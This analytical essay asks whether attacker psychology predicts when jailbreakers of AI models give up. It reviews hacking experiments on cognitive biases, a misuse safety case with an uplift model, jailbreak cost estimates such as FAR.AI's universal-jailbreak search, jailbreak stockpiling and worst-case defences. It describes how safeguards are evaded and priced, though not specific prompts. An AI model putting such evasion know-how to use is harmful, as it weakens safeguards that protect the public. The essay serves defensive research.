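In the network logs, Kim and colleagues found only one of 33 participants using techniques for keeping access, so either the network monitor missed most of these techniques or the language model found too many in the notes. They did find that self-described risk-takers made more use of techniques for getting in and collecting data. However, the number of techniques varied about 3.6 times as much as their statistical model allows, which makes the p-values too small. After a standard rough correction, the result for risk-taking is no longer significant.

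#### Threatening what attackers have gained

Charles River Analytics, another ReSCIND contractor, tested more directly whether attackers protect existing gains. In *CIRCE Study 1* (Guarino, Bhat and colleagues, 2025), 34 experienced participants attacked a simulated network in two one-hour sessions. In one session, the researchers let participants gain access to a machine easily and then threatened that access, while in the other they made no threat. The researchers varied the order of the sessions and set a different mission in each to limit the effect of learning from the first session.

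When their access was under threat, participants stole fewer files and used fewer of the commands needed to complete the theft. The study compared each person with themselves, which is a better design than GAMBiT's separate rounds. But the data sheet does not give effect sizes. It also lists two predictions that would have tested the explanation, but does not report whether they held. These were that attackers would take longer to secure a second machine and would spend more time investigating the defenders. The threat may have distracted participants without making them protective of their access.

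Sean Guarino, who led the project, explained the strategy in Charles River Analytics' *How cyberpsychology is shaping the future of cyber defense* as threatening early gains "so the attacker works hard to protect what they already have". The company ranks loss aversion among the most effective of the five biases it studied. (Guarino also suggests that defenders could exploit the biases of AI attackers, but these experiments tested only people.)

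GrammaTech's team did not find the same effect. It gave some participants login details for a protected machine and measured whether they preferred to keep attacking that machine or switch to another. Fry reports that participants overwhelmingly stayed on the target, with or without the login details. If nearly everyone stays anyway, the login details can hardly increase the number, so the experiment is weak evidence against the effect. The result may mean that hackers tend to continue with a target once they have started on it, whether or not they have been given something they would lose by switching.

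#### The chance to quit with the winnings

*A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025), a study at Vanderbilt University, gave hackers a clear opportunity to stop. The researchers recruited 22 students and analysed data from 17. The students had to break into three web applications in turn, for promised rewards of $5, $10 and $20. After each success they could leave with their winnings or go on, but if they failed at any stage, they would lose all their winnings. A message also warned that someone might detect and investigate the attack. Everyone actually received $50.

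Some students ran out of time, but none chose to leave. Yang and colleagues suggest that curiosity and the challenge mattered more to the students than the money, and that the sums may have been too small to cause much loss aversion.

Confidence could also explain it. Going by expected money alone, a student risking $5 to win another $10 should continue if the chance of success is above 33%. Under the standard values of prospect theory, leaving aside probability weighting, that threshold rises to 55%. For the last stage, with $15 at risk for another $20, the thresholds are 43% and 64%. Loss aversion therefore changes the decision only for students who think their chances are between the two thresholds. Students who had just broken into one application may well have thought their chances were above that range, but the study does not report what they believed.

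The same students also searched another application for eight hidden weaknesses. They did not know how many there were, had no time limit, and could stop whenever they liked. Six of the 17 said afterwards that they were satisfied or thought they had found everything. These six found about two fewer weaknesses than the others, a reduction of 25% (p = 0.029). The study found no significant relationship between how well people thought they had done and how many weaknesses they had found. A jailbreaker might likewise stop after getting an answer that only looks complete, although these students stopped after several successes and a jailbreaker may have had none.

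The studies count very different behaviour as loss aversion, and each version would mean something different for a jailbreaker:

| Study | Behaviour that counts as loss aversion | What a loss-averse jailbreaker might do |
|---|---|---|
| GAMBiT sensor | Avoiding detection | Stop when a ban looks likely |
| GAMBiT cue | Taking a risky shortcut to save time | Take bigger risks as the evening runs out |
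| Hackers' notes | Setting up more ways to keep access | Prepare spare accounts |
| Charles River | Defending access under threat | Behave well for a while to save the account |
| Web security | Leaving with the winnings | Stop after a partial success |

A provider cannot derive a quitting rate from this research's claim that hackers are loss-averse, because loss aversion may make someone stop, speed up or move to another account, depending on how it is defined.

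### Ambiguity aversion

Some ReSCIND researchers think ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, fits hacking better than loss aversion does. Loss-aversion models assume that attackers have some idea of their chances. In *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers on an unfamiliar network usually don't.

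In Daniel Ellsberg's classic example, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. Beliefs about the mixture cannot explain this preference, because someone who thought red was less likely in the second urn should prefer that urn when betting on black. Similarly, a hacker might attack standard software with well-known weaknesses rather than a custom-built program that could be easier to break.

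Carney and colleagues built a model to detect when attackers choose a safe, familiar action over an uncertain one that might achieve more. It estimates uncertainty from how new the action or target is, how complex the technique is and how much its results have varied. They ran it on 1,583 observations from 29 GAMBiT participants, alongside the project's loss-aversion model.

The loss-aversion model gave higher probabilities on average, 0.44 compared with 0.21 for the ambiguity model. However, 15% of the ambiguity model's estimates were above 0.5, while none of the loss-aversion model's were. Carney and colleagues accept that loss aversion currently explains more of the behaviour. They attribute this to the experiment, in which a failed attack on an unknown system carried no penalty comparable to getting caught.

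Neither comparison can show which theory is better. A model can assign high probabilities to a bias and still fail to predict what people do next, and the researchers did not test the models' predictions of participants' next moves. They also say that the loss-aversion model mainly captures risk aversion, so even a clearly better result for that model would not have been evidence for loss aversion in the strict sense.

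The argument for ambiguity aversion does apply to jailbreaking, where the chance of success is usually unknown. Ambiguity-averse attackers should prefer an approach with a known record to a new one, and some might give up when they run out of familiar approaches. But after fifty refusals of similar requests, an attacker knows fairly well that the odds are poor. Ambiguity aversion therefore probably matters most at the start, or when an attacker is deciding whether to switch to an unfamiliar model.

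### Repeated failures on a hacking practice site

The ReSCIND-funded evidence that most closely resembles quick, repeated attempts comes from picoCTF, an educational hacking platform. *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Capture-the-Flag Cybersecurity Competitions* (Carreira, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) analysed 525,771 answers that 26,716 people submitted to its practice site between 2020 and 2024. Solving a challenge reveals a short piece of text, called a flag, which the user submits as proof. Users can try again after a wrong answer or switch to another challenge at any time.

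Each wrong answer was associated with about 46% lower odds of success. The researchers' model gives an average user on an average challenge a 76.5% chance of success before any failures, and implies a chance of about 34% after three failures and less than 1% after ten. Yet people often kept trying, with a median of three wrong answers per person per challenge, and some gave more than twenty. Carreira and colleagues interpret this persistence as sunk-cost bias but acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

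Another attempt can be rational despite a low chance of success if it takes little time. Someone willing to spend an hour on solving a challenge should be willing to spend ten seconds on a 0.7% chance of solving it, because 0.7% of an hour is about 25 seconds. Trying again is also sensible after a near miss, and on 165 of the 378 challenges, at least one person submitted the right text in the wrong format. The logs do not record how much work people did between answers, so they cannot be used to distinguish stubbornness from quick guesses or real progress.

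Good solvers and easy challenges drop out of the data early, so people who have failed ten times are mostly weaker players on harder problems. This may also explain much of the fall in success. The model partly adjusts for differences between people and between challenges, but it cannot show that failing lowered anyone's chances.

Carreira and colleagues measured how often people succeeded after a given number of failures, but not how often they gave up. A researcher could use the logs to measure that too, for example by counting how many people who had failed a challenge five times never submitted another answer to it. This would give a quitting rate for thousands of people who were free to leave, though it would count anyone who kept working without submitting an answer as having quit.

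### From a company network to a chat window

A jailbreaker usually has less to lose than a network intruder, who may have spent a day gaining control of several machines and could lose them all if the defender notices. A refused request mostly leaves the jailbreaker where they started. They might lose a long conversation that was going well, or their account, which could matter if they rely on it for work. But losing an account matters little to anyone who can open a new one in minutes, so the Charles River result probably applies only to attackers who value their accounts.

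Sunk-cost bias requires only a series of failures, so it is more likely to carry over to jailbreaking. The same is true of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a success is due after a run of bad luck, which Fry also considers useful to defenders. But a few seconds of typing add little to the effort an attacker has already made. Sunk-cost bias would be strong only if attackers counted the whole evening's effort or had put serious work into each attempt.

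These biases would also have the opposite value for an AI provider. ReSCIND's defenders want attackers to persist with a decoy because it contains nothing and wastes their time, whereas a jailbreaker who persists may eventually succeed. The provider would benefit from persistence only if it could send the attempts somewhere harmless. Anthropic comes fairly close by passing blocked requests to a weaker model, but it tells users when it blocks them, so they know to try something else.

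The network experiments did not measure when people give up. GAMBiT's participants had agreed to two full days, and Charles River's to one-hour sessions. In GAMBiT's last two rounds, 42 of the 64 people with a place completed the exercise, and the results cover only those 42. Participants also had permission to attack and did not risk prison, so the experiments may underestimate how much real attackers fear detection.

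An AI provider could study sunk-cost bias more easily than these researchers, because it has the text and time of every attempt. It could check whether people who have already put more work into a request are less likely to quit. But stubborn people would produce the same pattern without the bias, since they work longer and quit less. To tell the two apart, the provider would need something unrelated to stubbornness, such as a day of slow model responses, that made the same number of attempts take longer for some people than for others.

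## The view that the attacker's costs are enough

A defender could work out how much time or money a jailbreak takes and how many attackers would spend that much, without modelling how attackers think. The idea comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker argued that people commit a crime when its expected utility is higher than what they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. On this account, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in the costs and benefits they face. A government can therefore reduce crime by making punishment more likely or more severe. By the same reasoning, an AI provider can reduce misuse by making jailbreak attempts slower, more expensive or more likely to end in a ban.

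Becker's theory still includes some psychology, because people who enjoy risk respond more to a likelier punishment than to a harsher one. But a defender who uses it doesn't need most of prospect theory, including the reference point that caused so much trouble in the hacking experiments.

### Measuring the cost of a jailbreak

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked out a detailed version of this approach for AI. Some of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer argues that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

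The attackers in the safety case are novices with little experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues use "misuse attempt" to mean a project in which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. One project might include hundreds of jailbreak attempts.

The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represent what such a project would need. It then pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards. Team members can take the requests in any order and try each one as often as they like. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). The results give an evasion curve for each member, showing how many requests that person had got through after a given number of hours.

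The developer tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their total, because real bans would interrupt their search and make the results erratic. To find out how much time to add, a second team tries to get around the identity checks on new accounts, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot use. Suppose a red-teamer takes 40 hours to get through ten requests and would have lost three accounts. If replacing an account takes eight hours, the curve shows 64 hours. The model therefore counts a ban only as lost time, and treats someone who would have been too frightened to continue as if they had opened another account and carried on.

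The red team should be better at jailbreaking than the attackers, so that it breaks the safeguards faster than a novice would. But if a skilled red-teamer loses interest after a week, the developer does not learn what a second week would have achieved. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a bonus for breaking the safeguards and dropping those who do much worse than the rest, partly to prevent boredom. The developer therefore has to consider when its red-teamers will quit, even though it does not try to predict when attackers will.

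If no attack succeeds, the developer has to extrapolate from zero successes. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that by January Anthropic had gone through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly any harmful request. Those hours are a total for all the testers, so they do not show how long one determined person would need.

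### From hours to harm

The second half of the safety case is an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. It calculates the expected harm per year as

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of misuse projects that people start each year, D is the average damage from a successful one, and p(t) is the chance that a project succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. The function f(t) describes how the time attackers are willing to spend on a project varies among them. For each length of project, the integral multiplies the chance of success by the share of attackers who will work that long, and adds up the results.

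The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant, for the assistant without safeguards, and for the assistant with safeguards. Experts estimate the first two success curves, using tests of the model's capabilities for the second. The curve with safeguards comes from the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker using the unprotected assistant makes Q requests per month, so r requests take r/Q months. Getting the same r requests past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) months. If a project would take two months without safeguards and evasion adds two more, the attacker has the same chance of success after four months as they would have had after two.

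Suppose 100 people start a project each year, and the safeguards double the time every stage takes. The chances of success below are invented.

| Attackers | Time each will spend | Success with no assistant | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 month | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 30 | 2 months | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| 15 | 4 months | 1% | 8% | 3% |
| 5 | 8 months | 4% | 20% | 8% |
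| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.35** | **3.60** | **1.15** |

Without safeguards, the assistant adds 3.25 successful projects a year. With them it adds 0.80, so the safeguards prevent about three-quarters of the added harm. If each success does $1 million of damage, the remaining uplift is $800,000 a year, which the developer compares with the limit it has set. (The published formula for the world without an assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This must be a misprint, because in this example it would give an uplift of −2.45, as if releasing the assistant prevented crimes.)

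The 20 most persistent people account for about 74% of the remaining successes, and the 50 who stop after a month account for none. A provider could therefore predict accurately when a typical attacker quits and still know little about the risk, which comes mostly from the few who continue much longer.

How much safeguards slow attackers down also depends on whether attackers have to get around them once or repeatedly. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak two weeks into an eight-month project can use it for the rest of the project, so the safeguards barely delay them. The hypothetical developer tries to make attackers keep finding new jailbreaks by updating its safeguards every 24 hours to block the ones it has discovered.

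### Where a theory of stopping enters

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the uplift model as a way to estimate how far safeguards "actually dissuade real-world misuse". But in the model's equations, safeguards don't change how many people start each year or how long each person keeps working. They reduce harm only because more people run out of time before they succeed. In Becker's model of crime, by contrast, the higher cost would deter some people from starting.

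The estimate of how much time attackers are willing to spend comes from a survey of experts. It implies a quitting rate per period of time, not per failure. In the example, 50% of attackers quit after one month, 60% of the rest after two months, and 75% of those left after four. These rates are the same for an attacker who has been refused a hundred times and for one who has received every answer. So the model does contain a theory of stopping, in which each attacker has a fixed amount of time to spend and failure doesn't change it.

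If failure did affect the budget, the estimate could change a lot. Take the 15 people who were going to spend four months:

| What the 15 attackers do when the safeguards get in their way | Expected successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spend four months, as planned | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Lose heart and stop after two | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Refuse to give up and continue for eight | 1.90 | 1.55 |

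The added harm falls by about 38% if these attackers become discouraged, but nearly doubles if they become more persistent, because the chance of success rises faster later in a project. Assuming a fixed budget is therefore cautious if failure discourages attackers, but not if they have a strong sunk-cost bias.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and accept that some are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the assistant affects risk only through the time a project takes, which rules out any effect on motivation. A developer could allow for stubborn attackers by assuming that everyone spends longer than the experts think. But to decide how much longer, it would need psychological evidence, which this approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

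The model also does not separate giving up on a jailbreak from giving up on the crime. In it, attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, however long evasion takes. If the safeguards were nearly perfect, these attackers would spend all their time on refused requests and do worse than if the assistant had never existed. Most real attackers would eventually go back to search engines or try another AI model. The developer can correct for this by never letting the estimated success rate with safeguards fall below the rate with no assistant. The developer would still need to know how soon people switch, since an attacker who abandons the assistant after a day has lost only a day. Persistence would then help the defender because the attacker loses more time, as when an intruder wastes hours on a decoy.

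The number of people who start may also change. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that better odds of success might attract more attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) allows for this in a calculation for a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, by adding AI-enabled attacks equal to some fraction of the existing number. Its estimates for a release with safety filters range from $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion, all above the $1 billion legal benchmark it uses. The fraction is an assumption, so the calculation has the same gap as the safety case, except that it concerns people's decision to start.

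A provider could test whether attackers have a fixed budget of time. If they do, doubling the time each attempt takes should halve the number of attempts they make before quitting. If they instead stop after a certain number of failures, they should make the same number of attempts and spend twice as long doing so. A day of slow responses, which could also help to isolate sunk-cost bias, would be useful for this test if the provider could tell which accounts belonged to attackers.

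### Effort estimates in 2026

The details of attacker behaviour matter little when jailbreaking the assistant takes far more time than its answers would save, or hardly any time at all. Clymer and colleagues note that experts can easily interpret a red-team result in either case.

*AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), found in July that the cost of a universal jailbreak varied very widely between models. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of four leading models. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields. They found 63 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so finding one cost an average of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6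 Sol, so they could calculate only a minimum cost for those two.

Almost anyone planning a serious crime could afford $58, so a provider can see that this barrier is too low without a theory of when attackers stop. The figure is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, but it also comes from random search, which is inefficient. When experts chose the combinations, 385 out of 500 worked on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The minimum costs for the two stronger models are less informative, because the tests left out methods that adapt to the model's responses. Such methods are often more complex and expensive, but they might succeed where fixed combinations fail.

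Timm and colleagues warn that attackers whom one model stops could look for another. A provider that raises the cost of jailbreaking its own model to $10,000 may only push attackers towards one that costs $58 to jailbreak. In the uplift model, the curve for a world without the assistant therefore has to include help from competitors' models, and has to rise whenever a capable but poorly protected one comes out. The provider's own uplift then looks smaller, even though the total risk has grown.

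Costs between these extremes are harder to interpret. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Seven hours might deter a merely curious person, but it is less than a tenth of two working weeks, the minimum for a misuse project in the safety case. Whether it stops a more serious attacker depends on how much of the project's time they will spend on jailbreaking, which nobody has measured.

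Price can also serve as a measure of effort. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and hired firms to look for jailbreaks on black markets. The hypothetical developer in the safety case goes further and buys any black-market jailbreak that sells for less than a novice might spend. That novice has less than $30,000, so someone who only wanted money would earn more by claiming Anthropic's maximum reward than by selling to one such attacker, although several buyers together might pay more.

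Anthropic's report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed attackers' characteristics and skills among the main reasons the company was unsure how much its models would help them. Better red-teaming would not remove that uncertainty, because red-teaming tests the safeguards, not the people who want to get past them.

#### When the cost suddenly falls

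An attacker can use a jailbreak that someone else found, so Anthropic's draft severity scale has a separate score for how easily an attacker can obtain a technique. A technique that is already public gets the top score, while one that took months of specialist work can score zero. Once someone publishes that technique, other attackers no longer need to do the work themselves.

Clymer and colleagues simulated this situation by making all the safeguards fail at once while novices were at different stages of their projects. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, because even an attacker with full access to the assistant needs time to finish. The developer in the safety case promises to respond within one month, so it would have time to improve the safeguards or restrict access. This argument does not work for crimes that take only a few days.

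The simulation also assumes that the new jailbreak does not change how many people start projects or when. That seems optimistic for a widely publicised jailbreak. People who gave up months earlier might hear about it and come back, so a provider cannot assume that everyone who has stopped has quit permanently.

Automation could also make estimates in human hours out of date. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons with its earlier bounty programmes on biological weapons. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. A developer that had used the human entries to estimate how much time attackers need would have to make a new estimate for anyone with a similar system.

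Attackers need no effort or money to evade a safeguard that is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and was disclosed by Anthropic in its August risk report. The safety case assumes that the developer keeps its safeguards in place.

### Attackers who save their jailbreaks

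Some attackers may go quiet because they have succeeded. A 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, considers someone who has found a strong jailbreak and can either use it now or save it for a more capable model. Using it now helps the provider discover and block it. Waiting is also risky, because someone else may report the same jailbreak, or it may not work on later models. If it still works on a more capable model, the attacker can do more with it.

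The essay's model has two parameters. The half-life h is the number of months after which a jailbreak has a 50% chance of still working. The doubling time τ is how long it takes for AI capabilities to double. The value of misuse grows by one unit with each doubling, so a jailbreak that would earn $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. If using it now is worth 1, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

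U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is how much more it is worth. The attacker should wait as long as the value is growing faster, in percentage terms, than the chance of survival is falling. The two rates are equal when 1/(τ + Δ) = ln 2/h, so the best delay is

Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ

or zero if that is negative.

The essay sets τ at 4.3 months, based on estimates by the evaluation organisation METR of the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, the best delay is 17.3 − 4.3, or about 13 months. The jailbreak would then have a 47% chance of still working, but would be worth about four times as much if it did, so waiting nearly doubles its expected value. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) has since put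 the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would make the best delay slightly longer.

A provider can change this calculation by finding and blocking jailbreaks sooner. If a jailbreak's half-life is below about three months, the attacker does best to use it immediately. The provider would then see more attacks in the short term, but on a weaker model.

The result depends heavily on numbers nobody knows. For comparison, the essay cites an estimate that undisclosed software flaws survive for a median of about five years. A jailbreak with that half-life would be worth saving for almost seven years. The assumption about value matters even more. If the value of misuse doubled each time capabilities doubled, instead of growing by one unit, an attacker would always gain by waiting when the jailbreak's half-life was longer than the doubling time τ, and so would never use it. The essay notes that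 value could grow faster than it assumes, or level off.

Real attackers also have reasons to act sooner. They may need money now, expect the police to catch them, or think they can use the jailbreak quietly without losing it. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no example of a stockpiled one.

The model includes only costs and benefits, not bias or frustration, yet it predicts that people will stop trying. It applies only to attackers who already have something worth saving. Someone with ten refusals and no success has no jailbreak to protect, although they might save an untested idea for a later model if they thought trying it now would reveal it.

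This makes a fall in the number of attempts ambiguous for a provider. The attackers may have given up or moved to another model, but the most capable of them may be waiting for a more powerful model. When one comes out, those who waited should return, but people who had given up might also come back to try their old ideas on it, and newcomers would arrive at the same time. Black markets might offer better evidence, but an attacker who is saving a jailbreak for personal use has no reason to sell it.

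## The view that defences should assume nothing about the attacker's mind

Even a defender who considers only the time and money an attack takes must estimate how much of each attackers will spend. Some researchers prefer not to rely on such an estimate, so they prepare for the worst an attacker could do, or limit the damage it would cause, regardless of the attacker's motives.

The purest version of this view is the maximin plan, which makes the defender's worst result as good as possible. In the game with two gates and one guard, the guard spends half the time at each gate, and the defender loses 5 points on average whichever gate the attacker picks.

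### Why a model can be worse than none

A behavioural model saves resources by predicting which targets attackers will probably ignore. If attackers go to those targets anyway, the defender may do worse than with no model. Pita, John and colleagues argued in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012) that this risk is especially serious in security, where information about attackers is often sparse and unreliable. Attackers also differ from one another. In IARPA's hacking experiments, the planted cues tended to affect experts less than novices, so a model fitted mostly to novices would be least reliable for experts, who can do the most damage.

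Even a large amount of data may not help if it covers too few defences. In *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015) examined why models that predict attacks accurately can still produce poor defence plans. Their explanation is that a model may have learned from many attacks against only a few plans, so it has little evidence of how attackers would respond to a new one. An AI provider could have the same problem. Millions of refusals under one set of safeguards show how attackers respond to those safeguards, but perhaps not how they would respond to stricter or looser ones.

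Attackers may also mislead a defender who is trying to learn about them. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studied a defender who works out what the attacker wants by trying different plans and watching the responses. It proved that the attacker can always do best by faking responses that lead the defender to the maximin plan, which the defender could have chosen without learning anything. In the two-gate game, an attacker who acted as if both gates had the same reward and penalty would get the guard to spend 50% of the time at gate A instead of 70%. Gate A would then be worth 3 points to the attacker instead of 1, and the defender would lose 5 points instead of 3.

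Most jailbreakers act separately and have little reason to mislead a provider for each other's benefit, but any one of them could exploit a forecast. If a provider watched accounts less closely once their users seemed to have given up, an attacker could stop for a week and then resume. Gan and colleagues still think learning from attackers' behaviour is worthwhile. They suggest that the defender commit in advance to departing slightly from whatever plan looks best, in a way that gives attackers less to gain from lying.

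### How MATCH works

Maximin is wasteful against a reasonably sensible attacker, because it gives full weight to choices that would be bad for the attacker too. Pita and colleagues designed a planning algorithm called MATCH as a compromise. It expects the attacker to pick the best target, but limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker picks another one. For every other target i, the plan must satisfy

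D* − D_i ≤ β(U* − U_i)

Here U* is the attacker's average payoff from the best target and U_i the payoff from target i. D* is the average result the defender counts on if the attacker chooses the best target, and D_i is the defender's result if the attacker chooses i. With β = 1, an attacker who sacrifices 2 points by choosing badly can cost the defender at most 2 extra points. In the two-gate game, the value of β has these effects:

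| β | Guard's time at gate A | Defender's loss if the attacker picks A | Defender's loss if the attacker picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximin) | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 60% | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 63% | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Very large (perfect reasoner) | 70% | 3 | 7 |

With β = 1, the guard spends 60% of the time at gate A, the same share as in the earlier quantal-response example. MATCH produces this split without an estimate of k, the parameter for how closely people's choices follow value.

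MATCH still makes two assumptions about the attacker that maximin does not. The first is that the defender knows the attacker's rewards and penalties. The second is that attackers make big mistakes less often than small ones, which is the main idea behind quantal response. Otherwise it would not make sense to tolerate bigger losses from bigger mistakes.

The worst case in jailbreaking is an attacker who never stops. A defender who plans for that case does not need to predict when attackers will quit, because an attacker who quits does no harm.

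### The 2012 test

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal-response planner in the game with eight gates and three guards. They recruited 363 people on Mechanical Turk, who played 8,823 games in 104 settings with different rewards and penalties. Four settings came from earlier work, and the researchers chose the other 100 from 1,000 computer-generated ones so that the two planners' plans were similar in some and very different in others. They kept β at 1 and set k at about 0.75.

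MATCH did significantly better in 44 settings and the quantal-response planner in 6. The other 54 showed no significant difference. MATCH therefore did as well or better in over 90% of settings, but more than half of the settings were draws. Each setting had only 25 to 42 players, so some real differences may have gone undetected.

The quantal-response model also predicted people's choices badly. In 83 of the 100 new settings, the shares of players choosing each gate differed significantly from the model's predictions. Even in the other 17, the planner beat MATCH only three times.

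A poor estimate of k could have caused this, so the researchers estimated it again for 15 of the settings that MATCH had won. The new values ranged from 0.01, which means almost random choice, to 1.39. With 41 new players, MATCH did significantly better in 8 of these settings and tied in the other 7. The model's predictions failed in all 15. The retest was somewhat unfair to quantal response because it used only settings where MATCH had already won. Still, a defender can't easily use a parameter that must be estimated again whenever the rewards change.

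### The 2013 reply

*Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games* (Nguyen, Pita and colleagues, 2013) said that MATCH looked like the "sole dominant algorithm" for handling human attackers. The group, which included four of MATCH's five designers, suspected that quantal response had failed because people do not base their choices on expected value, and that a better model might still beat MATCH.

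The full study, *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* by Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, came out the same year. They built a planner on SUQR, which scores each target by a weighted sum of its protection, reward and penalty. They fitted the three weights to about 330 choices, made by 33 people who had each played ten games in the 2012 test. SUQR's predictions then fitted the observed choices in 51% of the 100 newer settings from 2012, compared with 8% for quantal response.

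In all, 547 people played 11,102 games. For each comparison, the researchers chose 22 settings where the planners disagreed. The table shows how many settings each planner won by a statistically significant margin.

| Players and game | SUQR planner better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
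| Online workers, 24 gates, original weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 gates, improved MATCH | 5 | 14 | 3 |

The experts were 27 current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. When the planner was tested against them with weights learned from online workers, its lead was smaller. In the 24-gate game, the researchers estimated new weights from 388 choices, which increased the planner's lead.

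"Enough" data therefore meant between 300 and 400 choices. A large AI company sees far more refusals than that every day, though it would first have to work out which ones came from attackers. It might also need more data if attackers had more options. For a version of SUQR in which each target has its own constant, Sinha and colleagues calculated that the data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to T log T, where T is the number of targets. Going from 8 targets to 24 would require about 4.6 times as much data.

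The improved version of MATCH in the last row of the table used SUQR to measure the attacker's mistakes and choose β. It won three settings and lost five. Much of the SUQR planner's advantage over the original MATCH may therefore have come from better information about people, which a cautious planner can also use.

### A behavioural model as insurance

*Beyond Best Response* uses quantal response to protect against misjudging the attacker. In its simulations, a defender places decoys on a computer network and an attacker chooses one machine. When several machines are equally attractive to the attacker, the standard plan again relies on the attacker choosing the one that is best for the defender, while the quantal-response plan allows for attackers spreading out among them.

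The researchers tested one quantal-response plan, with k set at 2, against 18 simulated attackers, many of which did not follow quantal response. It beat the standard plan against 12 of them. Its largest advantage, 1.08 points, was against an attacker that always chose the nearly tied machine that was worst for the defender.

The hedge scored 0.12 to 0.24 points lower than the standard plan against four attackers who concentrated on a single best target. The standard plan's expected score in this game is about −77.6, so hedging loses at most about 0.3% if the attacker turns out to be nearly optimal. The loss is this small because the two plans put decoys on almost the same machines. In the two-gate game, where the plans differ more, the hedge scores a full point lower against a perfect reasoner.

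The benefits were small too. When the attacker did follow quantal response, the plan gained between 0.03 and 0.49 points in the main game, even if the defender had assumed the wrong k. The paper also reports gains of 46% to 175%, but these are relative gains from separate simulations with different payoffs. Each simulation covered a single attack by an attacker who could not learn from failure. A provider could apply the general idea by planning for a range of quitting rates instead of relying on one estimate.

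### Testing against attackers who adapt

AI security researchers also plan for the worst case. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test a defence against attackers who know how it works, adapt to it and have plenty of computing power. In such tests, they got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

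Such a test is a good way to find out whether a determined attacker can break a defence, but it does not show how many real attackers would make the effort.

### The price of assuming endless persistence

A provider that assumed attackers never give up could hardly release a model. Suppose 1,000 people try to jailbreak a model, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and nobody gets banned. If 30% of those still trying quit after each failure, about 3 people will succeed. At a quitting rate of 10%, about 10 succeed, and at 1%, about 91. If nobody ever quits, all 1,000 eventually succeed, and making each attempt less likely to work would only delay them. Since Anthropic thinks no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks, the provider would have to rely on catching attackers before they succeeded. The assumption is more realistic for software, which doesn't get tired, than for people.

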